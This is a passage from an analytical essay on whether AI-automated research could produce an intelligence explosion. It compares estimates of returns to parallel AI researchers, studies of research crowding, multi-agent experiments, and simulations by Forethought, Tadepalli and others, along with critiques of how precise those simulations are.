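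Growing fields may also have to hire less able people. If economists measure research effort by the number of researchers, this lowers λ just as duplication does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that falling average ability accounts for about half of what looks like duplication.

A third cause is fashion. After a breakthrough, researchers may crowd into the topic that produced it and leave other approaches unexplored.

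### Crowding after a breakthrough

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for crowding in 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year, and calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords dominate.

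The coefficient stayed roughly flat from 1990 until 2017, the year researchers introduced the Transformer. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years, while AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors and recorded 919,000 moves between AI, computer systems and theory. About 54% of the moves were into AI, which gained more people than it lost in every year of the data. The 54% is less striking than it sounds, because up to half of all moves could have ended in AI even if as many people had left the field as joined it.

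To measure the diversity of ideas, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. An idea counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and again after the Transformer, but declined after each jump. The number of ideas in use rose toward a higher ceiling after each breakthrough but later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Another decline seems to have begun since the arrival of large language models, though Lu and colleagues say the data after 2022 are too thin to be sure.

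They attribute the pattern to herding. In the standard theory of fishing out, progress depends on the number of researchers and how many good ideas remain, but not on how researchers divide themselves among topics. Several findings fit herding better than fishing out. Attention narrowed abruptly when one design became dominant, whereas depletion should be gradual. The share of new ideas in the rest of computer science also fell below its level before 2012. A better language model can't have used up the good ideas in operating systems, but it could have drawn away the people who would have found them. Abandoned ideas can also come back, as neural networks did with AlexNet after decades as a minority interest.

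This is good evidence that researchers crowd together, but weaker evidence that crowding slows progress. Counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas, since researchers may adopt a common vocabulary while their work stays varied. Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on a successful approach can be efficient, and AI capabilities improved very quickly during the years when attention narrowed. They found the same cycle in structural biology, after better electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. They did not measure how much further either field would have got with more varied research.

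The study does not provide a value for λ either. The harm it describes lasts longer than the harm from ordinary duplication, which ends as soon as researchers stop doing the same work. Lu and colleagues argue that the next breakthrough will combine ideas that the current approach has not absorbed, so neglecting those ideas now makes later discoveries harder. In the law of motion, this would look like a higher β, although researchers could undo it by returning to the neglected topics.

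### Why copies might duplicate less

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a λ of 0.75 for human researchers, so 100 times the effort makes progress about 30 times as fast. They argue that λ would be closer to 1 for AI, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. If this equal ability removed half of the gap between 0.75 and 1, as Ekerdt and Wu's estimate suggests, λ would be 0.875, and 100 times the effort would make progress 56 times as fast.

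That correction may be too large. The 0.75 comes from Bloom and colleagues, whose wage adjustment already allows for some of the fall in ability.

Copies could also be easier to coordinate. Trammell notes that new copies can start with everything an existing one knows about a project, and can share code and experimental results. A laboratory could give each copy a different idea to test and record every failure where the others can see it. This would reduce duplication within a company, but rival companies would still keep their results secret and race for the same improvements.

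### Why copies might duplicate more

A thousand copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to share blind spots. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of current AI and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell doesn't measure how often copies propose the same idea.

The closest measurements concern how groups of agents make decisions. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to choose between options. The evidence all four had seen pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence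 was almost always right.

A group therefore gains little from an agent's discovery if the other agents ignore it. But the single agent's success suggests that putting all the findings in one record for one agent to read could fix this. This should work until there are more findings than one agent can take in.

Azhar, Warren and Rohit Krishnan had earlier tested what happens when the answers of several different models are merged. Only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model survived merging. A mixture of models may therefore produce more varied ideas, but merging the answers may discard most of those ideas. Trammell still expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies differently or letting them learn from different experience.

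### Naam's doubts about large groups of agents

Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) that adding agents mostly makes work faster and does much less to help AI solve harder problems. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. Naam compares these gains with those assumed in models of self-improvement, first for up to 100 agents and then, by extrapolation, for up to a billion, where the gap becomes enormous. Naam concedes that there are fewer experiments to draw on than one would like.

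Naam also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured effort and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1. But the number of experiments depends heavily on how many chips are available, and agents may use extra tokens to design better experiments instead of more of them. The figures show that AI activity is a poor measure of research output, but not that the agents repeated each other's work.

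The best counter-evidence is an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarized in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). According to Clark, Ord found that four agents working together needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used about half as many, so the group could in theory finish in about half the time. A tenfold increase in agents had the same effect as a three- to fivefold increase in the tokens used by a single agent.

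These figures imply a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, which means that 100 times as many agents would make progress 9 to 25 times as fast. Ord had hoped for a lower value, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

Naam and Ord may both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a model's test score rises by 5 points whenever it uses ten times as many tokens, and ten agents achieve as much as one agent using four times as many tokens. Going from one agent to ten then adds 3 points, and so does going from ten to 100, so a graph of score against the number of agents soon looks almost flat. Yet 100 agents reach any given score 16 times as fast as one agent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6.

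Ord's measure is closer to the λ in the law of motion, which describes speed. But it covers only levels of performance that a single agent can also reach with enough tokens, a limitation that favors Naam. If an important discovery is beyond the AI's ability, as in the apple-picking model, more copies won't help, however fast they work.

Some large groups have solved very hard problems. In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution is widely attributed to a large group of agents. This counts against the idea that groups only do easy work faster, but we can't tell from one success how far a tenth as many agents would have got.

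Other comparisons mix the benefit of working in parallel with the benefit of doing more work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a group of agents scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test. But the group used 3.75 times as many tokens, and a single agent given that many might have closed much of the gap.

Even if λ were as low as 0.1, a million times the effort would still make progress about four times as fast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar point in general terms, calling it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers would have a negligible effect.

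### A limit on parallel work

All these calculations assume that λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar delays, since each step of a training run depends on the one before.

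In an alternative that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to Trammell, λ starts at 0.75 and falls as effort rises, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. The difference soon becomes huge:

| Rise in effort | Pace of progress if λ stays at 0.75 | Pace if λ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 100-fold | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 10-million-fold | 178,000 times | 13 times |

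The last row shows the increase in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for the ten years after AI matches human researchers. We can't tell from past records which column is right, because no field's research effort has ever grown that much in so short a time.

Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast researchers improve the means of working in parallel, such as simulators or software that coordinates agents. If these improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual comparison of r with 1 still applies. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep it rising.

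Coordination among AI agents has improved quickly so far. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected getting agents to work well in groups to take careful human design, like building a company, but now thinks AI can learn to organize the work itself. He bases this judgment on using the systems, and it is weak evidence about groups of thousands.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied these limits, and proposes giving groups of agents of different sizes the same task, such as speeding up NanoGPT training. Comparing how much each group achieves in a week would mix up λ and β, because the larger groups would use up the easy improvements sooner. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same speed-up would avoid this, since every group would face the same range of difficulty. 100 agents should need about a sixth of the time one agent needs if λ is 0.4, and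 about a twenty-fifth if λ is 0.7.

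## What the estimates imply for a laboratory staffed by AI

A laboratory that replaced its researchers with AI could have a far larger workforce almost at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match experts at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. λ determines how much progress would speed up at first, and r determines how far the technology would advance before the speedup faded away.

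### A one-off increase in the workforce

Suppose research effort rises N-fold and then stays at its new level. In the law of motion, the growth rate of A immediately rises by a factor of N^λ, then falls as ideas get harder to find. It is back at its old rate when

(A / starting A)^β = N^λ, which means A / starting A = N^(λ/β) = N^r

The table shows the effect of a 100-fold rise in effort at a laboratory whose efficiency had been tripling each year. The first two values of r are roughly those for the US economy and Stockfish.

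| r | Rise in A before growth is back at its old rate | Time this takes if λ = 1 | Time if λ = 0.4 | Time at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold | 3 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| 0.83 | 46-fold | 9 months | 19 months | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 100-fold | 11 months | 23 months | 4.2 years |

Even with an r as low as the US economy's, the laboratory would make 15 months of progress in 3 to 7 months. The growth rate would then keep falling and drop below its old level, which had depended on a workforce that grew every year.

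N is total research effort. If people account for a third of that effort, experimental compute stays fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, then 100 times the workforce raises N only 4.6-fold. At an r of 1, A would then rise 4.6-fold, instead of 100-fold, before its growth returned to the old rate.

### When better software enlarges the workforce

An AI workforce would grow as its software improved, because each gain in efficiency lets the same computers run more researchers. Whenever efficiency (A) doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β). With Stockfish's exponents, λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, that factor is 0.94, so each doubling slows growth by only about 6%, compared with 28% if the workforce were fixed.

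After ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, growth would still be at 54% of its initial rate, compared with less than 4% if the workforce were fixed. So if r is just below 1, growth would slow gradually, and the slowdown could take a very long time to matter.

Combining the one-off increase with the feedback changes the earlier result from N^r to N^(r/(1−r)), as long as r is below 1. After a 100-fold increase, A would rise 7-fold before growth returned to its old rate if r is 0.3, and 100-fold if r is 0.5. With Stockfish's exponents, A would rise several hundred million-fold, though the software would probably reach some physical limit first. A laboratory could therefore have years of very fast progress without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

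### A simulation of full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates the combined effect of a sudden increase in the workforce, feedback from better software and a limit on how good software can get. The simulation begins when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays the same.

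Davidson and Houlden first had to estimate how much this would speed up software progress. They discounted extra copies more than extra speed, because copies can duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6 and thinking and experiments given equal weight in research, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups of between 10 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

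They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, after the corrections described earlier. The median already accounts for fixed experimental compute, so it can be compared directly with 1.

They acknowledge that their estimate of the ceiling is mostly guesswork. They put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations, and assume that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would therefore make training roughly 10,000 times as efficient. AI could also improve on human learning, since the brain has around 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, far fewer than a language model of that size would get. Better teaching material and direct sharing between copies might help as well. Combining such factors, they place the ceiling between 10^6 and 10^16 times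 the starting point.

The simulation then doubles the software again and again. Each doubling takes

previous doubling time · 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

where p is λ multiplied by the weight on thinking, or about 0.3. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so after an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days.

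They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Progress, at recent rates | Chance of it happening within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Growing compute usually contributes an estimated half of each year's AI progress. Without that contribution, software has to supply all of it, so three years' worth of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

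The result depends more on the initial jump than on acceleration afterwards. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, software would have to double 20 times, a million-fold improvement, before progress became twice as fast. But r would fall below 1 long before then, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. By my calculation from their formula, progress would peak at most about a third faster than it was just after the jump. An eightfold speed-up that lasted a year, with no further acceleration, would produce four years of AI progress.

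Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, mainly because this version starts earlier, when they assume r is higher and the ceiling is further away.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Davidson and Houlden assume full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI's present contribution to research is large enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

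(efficiency from research effort) · (research effort from AI capability) · (AI capability from efficiency) > 1

The first elasticity is r. They set it to 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to the score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, which is doubtful given the findings on scale.

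Nobody has measured the second elasticity, so the researchers calculated how large it would have to be. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. Since doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

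The evidence so far suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume AI was adding little to productivity at that time. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey found, each point has raised productivity by an average of 9%.

That fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work. If output rises with the cube root of labor productivity, as in one of the estimates for Anthropic, the gain falls to about 3% a point. On the other hand, the average would not show a recent improvement. If the first 8 points had added nothing, the last 8 would have added 19% each, which is above the threshold.

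The threshold itself also moves with the estimate of efficiency growth. Keeping their other numbers, it works out as follows:

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% would already be enough if growth were 10-fold, which is Anson Ho's best guess. So the conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends on a growth rate that researchers still dispute. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If effort has grown faster than 3-fold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

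### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli argues that self-sustaining acceleration requires AI researchers to become both more capable and more efficient. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of tasks, the tasks left to people limit the laboratory's output. Tadepalli's central estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, is 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labor on 26% of tasks, the share of research work that Claude led at Anthropic in August, would multiply total research output by only 2.2. On 90% of tasks, it could multiply output by about 370.

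If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. A workforce that no longer grows makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

Each side of the condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns, the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research staff, at 1.07.

To estimate capability returns, a new quantity, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The distribution of the times people took on 96 of METR's tasks suggests that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research it could not yet do. Software accounts for a little under half of the horizon's growth, and compute accounts for the rest. On these figures, better software alone would shrink the share of research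 that only humans can do by more than two thirds a year, and the estimate of capability returns is 3.45.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges:

| | Central calculation | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
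| Both | | | | 49% |

The median for capability is well below 3.45 because the ranges for two inputs, the substitution between tasks and the distribution of task lengths, extend further down than up. Only the capability condition held in 37% of draws, and only the efficiency condition held in 7%.

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

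The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks in the table. METR's tasks are well-specified software problems, and Tadepalli has to assume their distribution continues smoothly to much longer research projects. The model also omits experimental compute, which makes acceleration look easier. It treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as merely more efficient at it, which could make acceleration look harder.

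A value of r just above 1 doesn't differ much in its effect from one just below it. If λ is 1 and efficiency is the limiting factor, growth speeds up by about 5% with each doubling of efficiency when r is 1.07, and slows by about 1% when r is 0.99. A laboratory might go through several doublings before its managers could tell which case they were in.

### Adding hardware and the rest of the economy

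Other technologies may improve alongside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which discoveries in one sector make research in the others more productive. Better AI also raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

An example with made-up numbers shows why these links matter. Suppose that making software 1% better raises yearly software progress by 0.8% and yearly hardware progress by 0.4%, and that making hardware 1% better raises hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither can accelerate alone, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.2%, which is enough for both to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues derive the general condition for acceleration, which is that the technological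 and economic feedback together must be stronger than diminishing returns.

In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not change this result if the other tasks are automated quickly enough.

The extra feedback is slower than the software loop because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Some of the economic feedback is already visible, as AI companies buy chips with their rising revenue and with money from investors who expect that revenue to keep growing.

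### Why the results differ

| Model | Research done by AI | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | All of it, from the start | Chips | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
| Cunningham and colleagues | As much as now | Human staff and chips | Feedback a little over half the required strength |
| Tadepalli | A growing share | Human staff and chips | Both conditions met in 49% of draws |
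| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% elsewhere | | Singularity within six years |

The first three models have central values of r between 1.0 and 1.2, so they imply similar rates at which ideas for AI software get harder to find. They differ mainly in the situation they describe. Someone could accept that the feedback is too weak today and still expect three years of progress in one year after full automation, which would raise the second elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues found too low.

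The models are not independent, so their rough agreement on r is weaker support than it seems. Davidson worked on two of them, Basil Halperin worked on two, and much of the data comes from Epoch AI.

λ explains another large difference. Chan and colleagues take Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, an r of 1.2 to 1.9, and project that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed there and nothing else got in the way. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, an r of 1.2 barely produces any acceleration. This is how much software would have to improve before progress became ten times as fast, leaving out any ceiling:

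| r | If the pace responds in proportion to effort (λ = 1) | If the response is as weak as Davidson and Houlden assume (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | A million-fold | 10^20-fold |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 10-million-fold |

The two columns have the same r but describe very different futures, and average growth rates can't show which is more accurate. Trammell adds that λ might fall as the workforce grows, in which case even the second column would be too optimistic.

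### Temporary spurts

A laboratory could also meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Once the parts it helps with most are cheap, the remaining parts will account for most of the cost.

Suppose that training a model has two stages, which cost the same, and that both had been getting 1.5 times as efficient each year. AI then learns to improve one of them 10-fold a year. The cost of training would fall as follows:

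| | Cost of the stage AI improves | Cost of the other stage | Overall gain in efficiency that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | |
| After 1 year | 5 | 33 | 2.6-fold |
| After 2 years | 0.5 | 22 | 1.7-fold |
| After 3 years | 0.05 | 15 | 1.5-fold |

Overall progress accelerates dramatically in the first year. By the third year it is back at its old rate, although AI is still improving its own stage as fast as ever.

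A spurt can also end because a part reaches its limit, as with GPU code that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed. Or agents may run out of improvements within their reach, as in the apple-picking model. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models faster to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. A laboratory that recorded its spending on each stage could recognise a spurt early, because spending would shift toward the stages that AI had not improved. A new model that could improve those stages might set off another spurt.

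Acceleration may also stay narrow. The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while progress in other skills, such as running a business or treating patients, continued at its usual pace. Those skills may depend on data that a laboratory can't generate. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though discoveries such as algorithms that learn from far fewer examples could broaden it.

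### Precise results from weak data

Figures such as 57% and 49% are less certain than they look. They come from a simple equation that gives a definite answer however poor its inputs are, and these inputs are partly guesses. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by about a factor of ten, and the estimated distance to the ceiling is based on rough analogies with the brain.

The simulations deal with part of this problem by drawing each input from a wide range, but they do not vary the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the usual equation makes growth proportional to a power of A largely because that is convenient, and that this choice drives some of the most striking results. With a power law, any growth that keeps outpacing an exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If the growth rate instead rises by the same amount with each doubling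 of A, rather than by the same percentage, progress accelerates forever but never reaches infinity. It would be hard to tell which equation is right from a few years of noisy data.

Ord also points out that in the equations, AI benefits from its own improvements continuously, whereas in practice each round of improvement takes time. If that time has a minimum, A can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain from each round. An earlier example, with β at 0.2, had infinitely many doublings in two years and four months. If each new generation of AI took three months to train, only nine generations would fit in that time. Laboratories can shorten each round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows by how much. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which some software progress goes into making training faster, and their results hardly changed.

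Ord thinks the models can still be valuable if they describe a limited period better than equally simple alternatives. As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The models may also be too conservative in one respect, because they mostly account for cheaper copies of AI researchers and leave out the effect of more intelligent ones.

The modellers accept much of the objection about precision. Davidson and Houlden write that their exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted" and that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They still conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new kind of AI. Tadepalli says that the 49% is not a probability, because the data are too noisy to support one, and that the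 finding about which quantity to measure next is more useful. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and acknowledge that the model may be wrong.

This is a good defense of using the models to find out which assumptions matter, but a weaker defense of the probabilities, even when rounded, because they leave out doubts about the equation. For example, Davidson and Houlden fix the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments at 1. If it were 0.71, close to the figure from US manufacturing, and the two inputs had equal weights, software progress could never exceed about 5.5 times its present speed. Three years of AI progress in one year requires software progress to average 6 times its present speed, so their 57% probability of this would fall to zero.
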